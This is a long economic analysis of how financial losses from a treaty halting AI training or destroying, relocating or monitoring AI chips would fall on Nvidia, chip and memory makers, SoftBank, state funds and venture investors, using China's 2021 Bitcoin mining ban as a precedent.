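Nvidia's shares fell 6.9 percent on April 16, 2025, cutting its market value by about $190 billion, more than 40 times the eventual charge. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 3 percent that day, so perhaps half the fall was specific to Nvidia. Even that half was far more than the charge and the lost sales combined, which suggests investors were mainly worried about future sales in China or further restrictions. The shares regained their earlier price within a month.

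The H20 charge equaled about 43 percent of the sales lost over the next three and a half months. Applying the same ratio to Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the current quarter gives a charge of about $56 billion. A complete stop to AI chip purchases would probably cost more. Nvidia could not use spare materials and factory time for other AI chips, as it could in 2025 when customers were eager to buy them, and it has since made much longer commitments to its suppliers. A charge of at least $129 billion, as in the second row of the earlier table, seems plausible.

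### TSMC

Nvidia keeps most of the profit on its chips. At the October quarter's pace, its data center products cost it about $108 billion a year and earn it three times that in gross profit. Even if its suppliers kept half of the $108 billion as profit, they would earn about $54 billion a year between them.

TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or somewhat over $20 billion of $122 billion. High-performance computing, a broader category that includes ordinary server and PC processors, made up 58 percent. Nvidia's sales have since doubled, so accelerators may now account for a quarter to a third of TSMC's revenue.

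TSMC depends less than Nvidia on AI, but it cannot cut its costs as easily. It has already bought the machines, and they depreciate whether or not they are running. If accelerators provide 30 percent of its revenue and other customers take up half of the factory time freed by a ban, revenue would fall by 15 percent. TSMC normally keeps about half of its revenue as operating profit, so if it cut no costs, that profit would fall by about 30 percent. It would still be very profitable.

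Processor production lines can switch to other products most easily, because TSMC makes phone and PC chips with the same families of manufacturing processes as AI chips. However, a new product takes months to go through the factory, and customers need a finished design. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, is harder to reuse because AI chips account for most of the demand for the largest packages.

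TSMC's expansion adds to the risk. Its capital expenditure was about $41 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, partly to serve expected AI demand. Nvidia's commitments to pay for manufacturing capacity would cover some of this spending, but TSMC might not enforce every contract against a customer it hopes to keep. Nvidia's prepaid expenses and other assets also grew by $6.5 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, and some of that may be advance payments to suppliers.

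### SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. The South Korean company SK Hynix is the largest HBM supplier, followed by Samsung and the American company Micron.

| Company | Approximate dependence on HBM in 2025 | Other business |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | a third of revenue | other memory chips |
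| Samsung | a few percent of revenue | phones, televisions, displays and other chips |
| Micron | 17 percent of revenue in the quarter to August | other memory chips |

The shares for SK Hynix and Samsung are rough estimates. All three shares understate how much the companies depend on AI, because AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary memory and storage.

Long-term contracts give memory makers some protection. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on prices and quantities for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Nvidia's commitments now run for several years. The memory makers would be paid for part of the lost demand if Nvidia honored those commitments, but would have to find other buyers if it canceled them.

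Factories can switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM fairly easily, but this would spread the loss to the rest of the memory market. HBM needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If a fifth of the world's DRAM production lines make HBM, switching them would add a quarter to the supply of ordinary DRAM, just as AI companies stopped buying it for their servers.

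Memory prices fall sharply when there is a surplus. When demand for phones and computers slumped after the pandemic, SK Hynix went from healthy profits to an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023. In 2025, it made an operating profit of 47 trillion won on revenue of 97 trillion. An AI ban could eliminate much of that profit even if the company switched every production line to other products.

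Much of the memory makers' loss would be a gain for people who buy phones and computers. Samsung's chip division, which earned a little over half of the company's operating profit in 2025, would lose money it would otherwise have made, but its phone division would pay less for memory.

### Broadcom and AMD

Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and sells networking chips for data centers. About $20 billion of its $64 billion of revenue in the year to early November 2025 came from AI, and it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months. Like Nvidia, it relies on TSMC's factories, so it could cut production without leaving its own machines idle. Another $27 billion of its revenue came from business software, which it would still sell under any of the proposals.

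Broadcom may be at greater risk from its financing for Anthropic than from lost sales. Its $29 billion guarantee of the debt behind Anthropic's leased chips is by itself larger than its AI revenue for 2025.

AMD had revenue of $34.6 billion in 2025. Nearly half came from data centers, but that includes ordinary server processors, and AI chips probably accounted for only about a fifth of the total. AMD's growth plans depend more heavily on AI. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as the purchases went ahead and AMD's share price rose. If a ban stopped the purchases, AMD would lose those sales but would not have to issue the shares tied to them, so its existing shareholders would keep a larger stake.

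### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's exports rose by about 35 percent in 2025, largely because of AI chips and servers. They reached $640 billion, or roughly 70 percent of GDP, and the economy grew by more than 8 percent. A sudden end to AI orders would probably cause a recession.

Export figures exaggerate Taiwan's dependence. Most of the price of the Nvidia chips in a Taiwanese-made server is profit for Nvidia, an American company, and the manufacturers that assemble the server keep only a small margin. Foreign investors own about 70 percent of TSMC, so people outside Taiwan would bear most of the fall in its market value. Taiwanese households would bear more of the loss through jobs, taxes and their own shares, since TSMC makes up around 40 percent of the local stock market's value.

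South Korea exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, mostly memory chips, which made up 24 percent of its total exports. If falling prices halved those export earnings, the country would lose about $87 billion a year, close to 5 percent of its GDP. South Korea produces a larger share of a memory chip's value at home than Taiwan does of an AI server's, so less of the loss would pass to foreign companies. But foreign investors own about half of Samsung and SK Hynix, which together made up more than a third of the Korean stock market's value in early 2026.

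### Why a limit on growth could hurt more than destruction

Chipmakers earn money by selling chips that add to the world's stock or replace worn-out ones. Suppose the world has 100 chips and would triple its stock within a year, so chipmakers would sell 200. If a treaty instead held the stock at 100, and each chip lasted five years, they would sell only about 20 replacements a year. Sales would be 90 percent lower, even though the world would still be using 100 chips. For Nvidia, this would mean losing about $290 billion of yearly gross profit.

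That could happen under MIRI's draft treaty if AI companies lost interest in expanding, even though the treaty permits new chips. But if legal uses kept tripling their need for chips every year, they would absorb the capacity idled by a training ban in about three months, even if the ban idled a quarter of the world's chips. Nvidia might also regain customers in China, since the treaty presumes approval for sales between members. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year.

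Plan A would delay most orders and later increase them. If the hundredfold expansion by 2033 takes seven years, world computing capacity must grow 93 percent a year. With the price of computing power falling 30 percent a year, spending on chips would grow about 35 percent a year. That is less than the 75 percent growth Nvidia expects next year, but it would last much longer. Chips made anywhere could go to the new foreign sites, so relocation would not reduce sales.

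Nvidia's high margin would help it through the initial pause, because it could keep its unsold chips and sell them later. If prices fell 30 percent a year, a chip that now sells for four times its cost would stay above that cost for almost four years. A shorter pause would not necessarily lead to a large write-down, provided customers still wanted the older chips. Six months without data center sales would delay about $161 billion of gross profit, and Nvidia would need cash to pay its suppliers in the meantime.

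### Destruction followed by replacement

If governments destroyed existing chips but let companies buy new ones, Nvidia could gain. Replacing the computing power it has sold since the start of 2025 would cost about $450 billion at current prices, roughly a year of its data center sales at the October quarter's pace.

Sales would not double, because Nvidia's suppliers are already busy. In the short run, chips that customers had planned to add would instead replace the destroyed ones, and the extra demand would mostly lengthen the waiting list. Power is one of the limits on Nvidia's customers today, but destruction would leave many buildings with power and no chips, so customers would be ready to install whatever Nvidia could deliver. If the shortage let Nvidia raise prices by 25 percent without losing sales, it would earn an extra $108 billion a year.

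Fewer customers might be able to pay for new chips. Alphabet could replace its servers with its own money, but CoreWeave would still have to repay the loans on its destroyed chips. Lenders and shareholders would also worry that a government might destroy the replacements. Nvidia would gain most if governments compensated the owners or convincingly promised to leave the new chips alone.

The table compares Nvidia's gross profit from data centers with its October pace of $322 billion a year. It leaves out the growth that investors expected.

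| Regime | Effect on yearly gross profit | Charge for stock and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place; legal demand keeps growing | little change after a few months | little or none |
| Monitored in place; world capacity stays flat | loss of about $290 billion | large |
| Relocated; new chips permitted | little change, or a small gain if owners replace old chips instead of moving them | little or none |
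| Destroyed; replacement permitted | gain of up to about $108 billion if prices rise by 25 percent | none |
| Destroyed; new chips banned | loss of $322 billion | $129 billion to $422 billion |

Under Krueger's proposal, governments would also dismantle the factories' production lines. TSMC and the memory makers could not then switch those lines to other products, and ASML would lose future orders for its machines. The same lines make chips for phones and computers, so Apple and other companies that sell no AI chips would also lose. Governments could limit this damage by dismantling only the advanced packaging and HBM lines, but the remaining factories could still make the processors for AI chips.

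## SoftBank, Gulf state funds and venture investors: owners of the labs

The investors who own the labs would bear the loss of the labs' future growth. The most exposed large investor is probably SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company that has borrowed heavily to buy shares in OpenAI. Gulf and Asian state funds have also bought into the labs, but most of them are large enough to lose the money without much trouble. Venture funds invest mainly on behalf of pension funds, endowments and rich families, and these clients would bear most of the venture funds' losses.

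### What SoftBank owns and owes

SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion in OpenAI by the end of September 2026 and valued the stake at $99.6 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026). On October 1 it invested another $10 billion, which brought its holding to about 13 percent. If the new shares are worth what they cost, the whole stake is worth $109.6 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $840 billion.

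That value comes from a private funding round. SoftBank bought its last $30 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has no daily share price, so a fall in its value might take months to appear in SoftBank's accounts, whereas investors in listed companies would see a fall within minutes.

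SoftBank first financed those shares with a one-year loan. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists the lenders as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, which offered up to $40 billion without collateral. SoftBank drew $30 billion and repaid the last $25.9 billion in September, six months early.

Most of the repayment came from new borrowing, including $11.87 billion from a two-year loan, $7.35 billion raised against SoftBank's Intel shares and $5 billion more borrowed against its shares in Arm, the British chip designer it controls. Around 20 banks joined the two-year loan, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank paid for the October shares by selling bonds. The refinancing gave SoftBank more time and moved much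 of the risk from five banks to a larger group of banks and bondholders.

SoftBank borrowed a further $10 billion in August under an agreement linked to OpenAI's shares. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) describes SoftBank's OpenAI stake as the collateral and says many of the same lenders had helped SoftBank buy it. More precisely, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026), the formal collateral is the borrower's cash account, but a large fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares can force the borrower to add cash or repay early. SoftBank guarantees the loan, according to 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026), so it would have to provide the money just when its largest AI investment had lost much of its value.

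It could probably do so. SoftBank had ¥5.0 trillion of cash and similar assets at the end of September, or about $32 billion at ¥155 to the dollar. The October payment to OpenAI would have left about $22 billion, more than twice the loan.

### If OpenAI lost half or nine-tenths of its value

SoftBank judges its financial health by net asset value, the value of its holdings minus its net debt. At the end of September, net asset value was ¥59.8 trillion ($386 billion) and net debt was 15.9 percent of the value of the holdings. These figures imply holdings of about $459 billion and net debt of about $73 billion. The October purchase added $10 billion to both, which raised net debt to 17.7 percent of holdings.

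The table shows what a fall in OpenAI's value would do from there, first on its own and then if everything else SoftBank owns also lost half its value.

| Fall in OpenAI's value | Fall in other holdings | SoftBank's loss | Remaining net assets | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | $386 billion | 17.7 percent |
| One half | None | $55 billion | $331 billion | 20.0 percent |
| Nine-tenths | None | $99 billion | $287 billion | 22.4 percent |
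| One half | One half | $234 billion | $152 billion | 35.4 percent |
| Nine-tenths | One half | $278 billion | $108 billion | 43.5 percent |

SoftBank tries to keep its loan-to-value ratio below 25 percent in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency. It could lose nine-tenths of its OpenAI stake and stay within the normal limit if its other holdings kept their value. But after such a loss, an 11 percent fall in those holdings would break the normal limit, and a 37 percent fall would break the emergency one.

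SoftBank's other holdings would almost certainly lose value too. Arm made up 60 percent of the value of all its holdings, including OpenAI, in June, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), and much of Arm's recent rise came from hopes of selling more processors to AI data centers. SoftBank's net assets rose from ¥40.1 trillion in March to ¥72.3 trillion in June, then fell to ¥59.8 trillion in September, while it left the value of its existing OpenAI shares unchanged. The fall from June to September was about four-fifths of what SoftBank would lose if OpenAI lost nine-tenths of its value, and SoftBank kept borrowing throughout. Lenders would probably be less patient if a law had caused the fall and Arm's shares had little prospect of recovering.

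SoftBank's debt ratio also leaves out loans secured on shares, which the company deducts from the value of those shares instead. The rating agency S&P counts these loans as debt and put the ratio at 33 percent at the end of March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*, compared with SoftBank's own 17 percent. By August, insuring SoftBank's debt against default for five years cost about 3.5 percent of the insured amount a year, the highest rate for any Japanese company.

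The loss would look worse in the audited accounts. SoftBank's shareholders had book equity of ¥17.6 trillion in March, less than a third of September's net asset value, mainly because the accounts do not carry Arm at its market price. A 90 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost ¥15.3 trillion ($99 billion), or 87 percent of that equity. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, might absorb part of this, because he directly owns 17 percent of Vision Fund 2, the SoftBank fund that holds the OpenAI shares, according to *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*. If he bore that share of the loss, SoftBank's part would fall to $82 billion.

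SoftBank's shareholders would probably lose less than the fall in net assets, because the shares trade for less than the holdings are worth. At the end of June they traded at 47 percent of net asset value. If that discount held, the nine-tenths collapse would cut SoftBank's market value by about a quarter, or roughly $50 billion at its August price.

SoftBank's cash loss would also be smaller than its paper loss. It paid $64.6 billion for its OpenAI shares. If their value fell by half, SoftBank would lose its whole paper gain but only about $10 billion of the money it put in. After a nine-tenths fall, it would lose $54 billion of its own and its lenders' money.

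### SoftBank as OpenAI's landlord

SoftBank would also lose money if OpenAI could not pay rent. Its energy company, SB Energy, plans to build, own and operate an 8-gigawatt AI complex in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Singh. Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power bills at the site, which would shift some of SoftBank's loss to Nvidia, but mostly for buildings that had already opened.

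A SoftBank subsidiary's change of plan in 2026 gives some idea of what stopping construction might cost. The subsidiary had paid $9.48 billion toward power equipment for American AI data centers when it decided it needed different equipment. 日本時事新聞 reports a loss of $3.73 billion, or 39 percent of that sum. Suppliers kept $2.85 billion in deposits, and the rest of the loss came from changing and settling contracts. SoftBank attributes none of the loss to the Ohio site.

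In return, the suppliers offered discounts of up to $2.1 billion on purchases over the next ten years. If a treaty ended construction, such discounts would be worthless, and every other developer would be trying to cancel orders at the same time. A loss of 39 percent may therefore be an underestimate. However, a legal ban might release SoftBank from contracts that it had to pay to exit in this case.

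### State funds could mostly absorb the loss

State funds rarely publish the size of their stakes in labs, so the table shows how much a $10 billion loss would hurt each fund. The fund sizes are rough 2025 figures. GIC, one of Singapore's two big state investors, does not publish its size. The $100 billion figure for MGX, an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, is a target.

| Fund | Approximate size | Known AI investments | $10 billion as a share of the fund |
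|---|---|---|---|
| Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia | $900 billion | owns Humain, which put $3 billion into xAI | 1.1 percent |
| GIC, Singapore | $850 billion | co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 | 1.2 percent |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $550 billion | Anthropic and xAI; a $20 billion data center venture with Brookfield | 1.8 percent |
| Temasek, Singapore | $325 billion | Anthropic; a data center partnership with BlackRock and MGX | 3.1 percent |
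| MGX, Abu Dhabi | $100 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; part of the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers | 10 percent |

A $10 billion stake no longer requires a very large investment, because Anthropic's share price rose about fourfold between the February round and its first day of trading. An investment of $2.5 billion in that round would have become $10 billion. SoftBank's OpenAI stake equals 28 percent of its net assets. PIF would need about $250 billion in the labs to be as exposed relative to its size. Its known $3 billion investment in xAI, now part of SpaceX, is 0.3 percent of the fund. If the Qatari fund supplied half the money for the Brookfield venture, that would be about 2 percent of its assets.

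An older purchase may matter more. In 2024 Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund of more than $300 billion and a founder of MGX, bought roughly 3 percent of Anthropic for $500 million from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. If Mubadala kept all the shares and new share issues have since halved its percentage, they were worth about $26 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading, or some 8 percent of the fund. If Mubadala lost them, all but $500 million of the loss would be unrealized gains.

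MGX is the exception because it invests in little besides AI. A treaty that destroyed the chips could ruin MGX as a separate company, but other Abu Dhabi funds manage well over $1 trillion and could rescue it. Those funds would have little reason to repay loans they had not guaranteed, so the main risk to outsiders is the debt MGX's own companies have taken on.

Some funds could pay less easily than their size suggests. Much of PIF's money is in Saudi companies and construction projects that it could not sell quickly. But a fund that has not borrowed against its shares can hold them while prices fall, whereas SoftBank's lenders could force it to sell Arm shares in a falling market.

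### Governments that own shares and host chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also buy AI chips and provide sites for them. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI plans to use 1 gigawatt. Humain, a Saudi AI company, plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. In November 2025, the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, which owns shares in the labs.

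Private shareholders could lobby against a treaty or sue for compensation afterward. The UAE could instead set conditions for signing. It might ask for a licensed site in Abu Dhabi, a share of the computing power there, or compensation that private investors wouldn't get.

Hosting a data center could be worth more to a country than its shares in the labs. At the mid-2026 prices in the Carnegie model, a 1-gigawatt site would take in about $24 billion a year. If the host country kept a tenth of that through taxes, electricity sales and its share of the profit, it would receive $2.4 billion a year and recover a $10 billion loss on lab shares in a little over four years. A training ban would lower rents and slow the recovery, but a shortage of approved sites could speed it up.

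The Gulf governments' bargaining position has a serious weakness because they do not make the chips. A Gulf state that refused to sign MIRI's treaty could keep its existing chips but would find it very hard to buy more, because members could not sell to it. It would probably get better terms by negotiating early, while Washington and Beijing still needed other countries to join, than by holding out. The two powers might also prefer to concentrate chips at sites that each could reach in a crisis, as in Plan A, rather than in the Gulf.

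Singapore has less bargaining power. It hosts many data centers but has little land or spare electricity, so it could not easily offset GIC's and Temasek's losses by hosting chips moved from other countries.

### How venture losses reach pension funds

A venture fund gets nearly all its money from outside investors, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families. Its managers typically charge a yearly fee of about 2 percent and keep 20 percent of the profit. The outside investors therefore bear any loss of the money they put in and most of any lost profit.

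Suppose a fund bought shares in a lab for $100 million and they are now worth $1 billion. If it sold them, the managers would receive $180 million of the $900 million profit, and the outside investors would receive $820 million, including the $100 million they had paid. If a government destroyed the lab's chips and the shares became worthless, the outside investors would lose that $820 million. The managers would lose the $180 million they had not yet received but keep the fees they had already collected.

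Few institutions have enough in venture funds for losses on AI labs to threaten them. Large American university endowments often keep around 10 percent of their money there, while public pension funds usually keep much less. If an endowment has 10 percent in venture funds and a quarter of that is in AI labs, a 90 percent fall in the labs' value would cost it 2.25 percent of its assets. A pension fund with 2 percent in venture funds and the same mix would lose 0.45 percent. Neither figure includes losses on their shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other listed companies.

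Early investors who have already sold their shares would lose nothing, because the buyers took on the risk. FTX paid about $500 million for its Anthropic shares, and its estate sold them in 2024 for around $1.3 billion. The estate missed most of the later gains, but no later treaty could take back the money its creditors received.

A listing lets many more early investors do the same, although they usually have to wait months before selling most of their shares. An investor who paid $10 a share could recover the full cost by selling about a tenth of the holding at Anthropic's first-day price of $97. If the rest later became worthless, the investor would have lost a lot of paper wealth but no money overall. Someone who bought that tenth on the first day would lose everything they paid. So the longer the shares trade before a treaty, the more of the loss shifts from venture funds to the public.

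### Suppliers that own their customers

The largest cloud and chip companies also own shares in the labs. Some of the percentage stakes below have shrunk because the labs have issued new shares.

| Owner | Stakes | Business with the same companies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025; a promise of up to $5 billion for Anthropic | rents computing to both |
| Amazon | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by 2025; an agreement in 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI | rents computing to both |
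| Alphabet | about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 | rents TPUs to Anthropic and competes with it |
| Nvidia | a $30 billion investment in OpenAI; a promise of up to $10 billion for Anthropic; close to 13 percent of CoreWeave | sells chips to the labs' clouds and to CoreWeave |

When a company's loss is a gain for a firm it partly owns, its stake can offset some of the loss. Suppose Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, and a training ban releases OpenAI from $10 billion of rent that it would have paid Microsoft. Microsoft loses the $10 billion, but its share of OpenAI's gain is $2.5 billion, so its net loss is $7.5 billion if OpenAI stays solvent. If OpenAI fails, the gain goes to its creditors, and Microsoft loses its stake as well as the rent.

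If the chips are destroyed, there is no such offset, and the cloud's stake in the lab loses value as well.

Investors also record the same fall in value at different times. SoftBank records changes in its estimate of OpenAI's value as profits or losses. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's own profits and losses, and OpenAI's losses have already reduced the stake's book value far below what investors would pay for it. A collapse of OpenAI would therefore cause a smaller write-down at Microsoft than at SoftBank, even though Microsoft owns more of the company.

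One loss can lower the value of three companies. Suppose SoftBank owns a finished data center, including the chips, and rents it to OpenAI. A government then destroys the site, the lease ends and nobody receives compensation. SoftBank would have earned $10 billion in rent after running costs, and OpenAI would have made $20 billion from the site after paying the rent. SoftBank also owns 13 percent of OpenAI, and Nvidia owns 3.5 percent, roughly what $30 billion bought in early 2026.

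| Company | Fall in the company's value | Loss borne by its own shareholders, counted once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20.0 billion | $16.7 billion (owners other than SoftBank and Nvidia) |
| SoftBank | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Nvidia | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Sum | $33.3 billion | $30.0 billion |

The true loss is $30 billion, the income that the site would have earned for its owner and its tenant. The middle column is $3.3 billion higher because it counts SoftBank's and Nvidia's share of OpenAI's fall in value twice. If a state fund owned a tenth of SoftBank, the fund's accounts would show $1.26 billion of the same loss again.

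SoftBank's loss would fall to $10.6 billion and Nvidia's would rise to $2.7 billion if the lease required rent even after the destruction, OpenAI defaulted, and Nvidia had to pay SoftBank $2 billion under a guarantee.

### What owners would lose under each regime

If chips stayed in place and a ban stopped training, OpenAI could plausibly lose about half its value. The earlier best-case estimate for Anthropic was a 45 percent fall, and OpenAI has less cash. If the chips were destroyed, OpenAI's shareholders could easily lose 90 percent or more of their stakes, since suppliers would claim much of what was left. For relocation, the table uses a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value to account for a few months of interruption and lost customers, but this figure is only a guess.

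| Regime | SoftBank's loss on OpenAI | A Gulf government with shares and data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place; training banned | $55 billion | loses on its shares but keeps the rent from its data centers, at lower prices |
| Relocated within months | $11 billion | gains if chips move to its sites; loses if its own chips must leave |
| Destroyed | $99 billion | loses its shares and its data center income, unless it negotiates compensation |

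These owners' interests would differ most under relocation. SoftBank might have to abandon the Ohio site, where it would have few other uses for 8 gigawatts of power equipment, while Abu Dhabi filled a campus it had already begun to build.

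## Two real forced removals: China's Bitcoin mining ban and US removal of Huawei equipment

No government has yet forced owners to move or scrap large numbers of AI chips. But China forced Bitcoin miners to move or scrap their machines in 2021, and the United States is still making small telecom carriers remove Chinese network equipment. China's ban was closest to relocation, because owners could take their machines abroad. The US program is a case of destruction with replacement permitted, because carriers must destroy the old equipment but can buy replacements from other suppliers.

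### How China closed its Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to guess the solution to a puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner wins new bitcoins (6.25 in 2021). A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of all the guesses. If many machines stop, the software makes the puzzle easier a few weeks later, and the remaining miners share the usual payout of about 900 coins a day.

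China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, as Rauchs reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021). Many Chinese owners were used to moving their machines to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back in the dry season to Xinjiang, where most of the electricity came from coal.

In May 2021, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown, and Inner Mongolia and Qinghai closed their Bitcoin mines. Xinjiang ordered its mines to shut on June 9 and Sichuan on June 18, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders* (2021). Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that power companies cut off the Sichuan mines at midnight on June 20. On September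 24, the national planning agency extended the ban nationwide. The Sichuan owners had little reason to expect the shutdown, since Feng and Borak found that local authorities had once praised nine of the 26 mines in the province's order as model users of surplus electricity.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's mining power fell by 38 percent in June, then grew by 20 percent over July and August. By late December, it had nearly returned to its level before the ban, and it set a record in February 2022. The table combines these figures with later ones from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

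| Country | Share of world mining power, April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 percent | about 0 | 21 percent |
| United States | 17 percent | 35 percent | 38 percent |
| Kazakhstan | 8 percent | 18 percent | 13 percent |
| Russia | 7 percent | 11 percent | 5 percent |

Miners moved abroad more slowly than the recovery suggests, because more than half of the recorded growth between August and January was in China itself. The Cambridge researchers doubt that so many machines could have restarted there within weeks. They think many Chinese miners had kept running and hidden their location behind foreign servers. China still had 14 percent of the world's mining power in October 2025, according to Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

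### Mine owners lost months of income

Bit Digital, a mining company listed in New York, had 35,090 of its 43,606 machines in China at the end of April 2021. By the end of June it had sold about 11,000, partly because some were unsuitable for a long journey, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. Another 14,500 were on their way to the United States or waiting for installation there.

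The rest of Bit Digital's machines left China by the end of September, and the whole fleet was in North America by mid-November. But Bit Digital (2022) told investors that only about 39 percent of its machines were running in mid-March 2022, almost nine months after Sichuan cut the power. The company already had about 7,000 machines working in the United States before the ban. If those were still running, fewer than a fifth of the machines it had brought from China were in operation. Its managers described a tight market for data center space and expected to finish getting the machines running in the second half of 2022.

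A separate company, BIT Mining (2022), was somewhat quicker. By February 2022 it had moved all its Bitcoin machines to the United States and Kazakhstan, and about 62 percent of their capacity was in use.

These delays suggest that the six months assumed for a move in the earlier sections is optimistic. If rents fell at the rate assumed there, nine idle months would cost an owner at least 23 percent of a chip's remaining income, and CoreWeave would probably not survive a move that long. AI chips also need better cooling and networking than Bitcoin machines, which can run in a simple shed, so new sites would be harder to find at short notice. But this evidence comes from only two listed companies, which moved mainly to the United States, and owners who trucked machines to Kazakhstan may have restarted sooner.

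Bit Digital still made a profit of $4.9 million in 2021, thanks to a lucky rise in the price of bitcoin. It recorded about $46,500 of revenue for each bitcoin it mined that year, up from $14,000 in 2020. At the 2020 price, its revenue would have been $29 million instead of $96 million.

Owners who needed cash quickly had to sell while prices were falling. According to Forkast, the price of Bitmain's S19, a recent model, fell 25 percent, from about $6,176 on June 15 to $4,632 on June 23, and few people were buying even at the lower price. Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* (2021) recorded that used machines lost 32 to 36 percent of their resale value over the whole of June. Bitcoin's own price was also falling, so the ban caused only part of the decline.

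Some losses fell on people who had never owned a mining machine. Poolin, a Chinese company that combined the work of many miners, had sold tokens that paid holders the income from a set amount of mining power. It suspended the payments, and its bitcoin token lost more than half its value between May and early July. The token holders were in a similar position to a lab that has prepaid CoreWeave for computing it might never receive.

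### Buildings and power stations could not move

BIT Mining wrote down its property and equipment by $9.8 million in the third quarter of 2021 and another $9.3 million in the fourth. The second charge came mainly from the closure and demolition of its data centers in Sichuan. Much of the electrical equipment at Chinese mines was probably also hard to sell abroad. Kevin Zhang of the US mining firm Foundry warned buyers that most of it did not meet Western safety standards.

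Sites abroad gained customers. Mining companies in Kazakhstan, including some of the smallest, received a flood of calls from Chinese owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). The boom there was short. Power cuts began in late 2021, and the government raised taxes on mining. BIT Mining dropped its plan to build a data center in the country and invested in a site in Ohio instead.

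Power producers in China lost customers who had paid well. One hydropower station owner told Yicai Global (*China small hydropower plant owners want out due to operational issues*) that miners paid 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while the grid company paid 0.26, or 19 percent less. The grid also could not take all the power. In 2020, Chinese hydropower stations released enough unused water to generate 30 billion kilowatt-hours.

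Yunnan's authorities told 246 small and medium-sized power stations to stop supplying miners, who had used about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Forkast. At the prices above, those stations would together lose about $19 million a year if the grid bought all of that power and $99 million if it bought none.

Some owners put their hydropower stations up for sale that summer. Borak blamed the ban in *Hydropower plants go on sale in China amid mining crackdown*, while Yicai Global blamed environmental rules and poor profits. The station owner's figures support Yicai Global's explanation. He paid 80 million yuan for his station in 2011 and made a little over 1 million yuan a year from it, so even with miners as customers he was decades away from recovering his money.

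### The machine makers found other buyers

Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, stopped selling them from stock on June 23, 2021, to avoid pushing used prices down further. It kept taking orders for later delivery. Bitmain is private, so its profits for that year are not public.

Its rival Canaan (2021) reported record revenue of $204.5 million in the first full quarter after the Sichuan order, up 22 percent from the previous quarter, and net income of $72.5 million. It sold 13 percent more computing power, at a price about 8 percent higher per unit. Customers also paid more in advance, so Canaan held $159 million for machines it had not yet delivered.

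Canaan managed this by selling abroad. China provided only 2.8 percent of its revenue in 2022, although the share was back to 30.3 percent by 2024 while the ban was still in force. Nvidia had no other market for most of its H20 chips.

### Miners outside China earned more

Miners elsewhere did not gain at first. Until the software made the puzzle easier, each of their machines won bitcoins at the same rate as before, and the coins that the missing Chinese machines would have won were delayed. Miners' total income fell from $80 million on April 15 to $13 million on June 26, according to DSHR's Blog (2021). The price of bitcoin dropped by about half in that time, which accounts for much of the fall.

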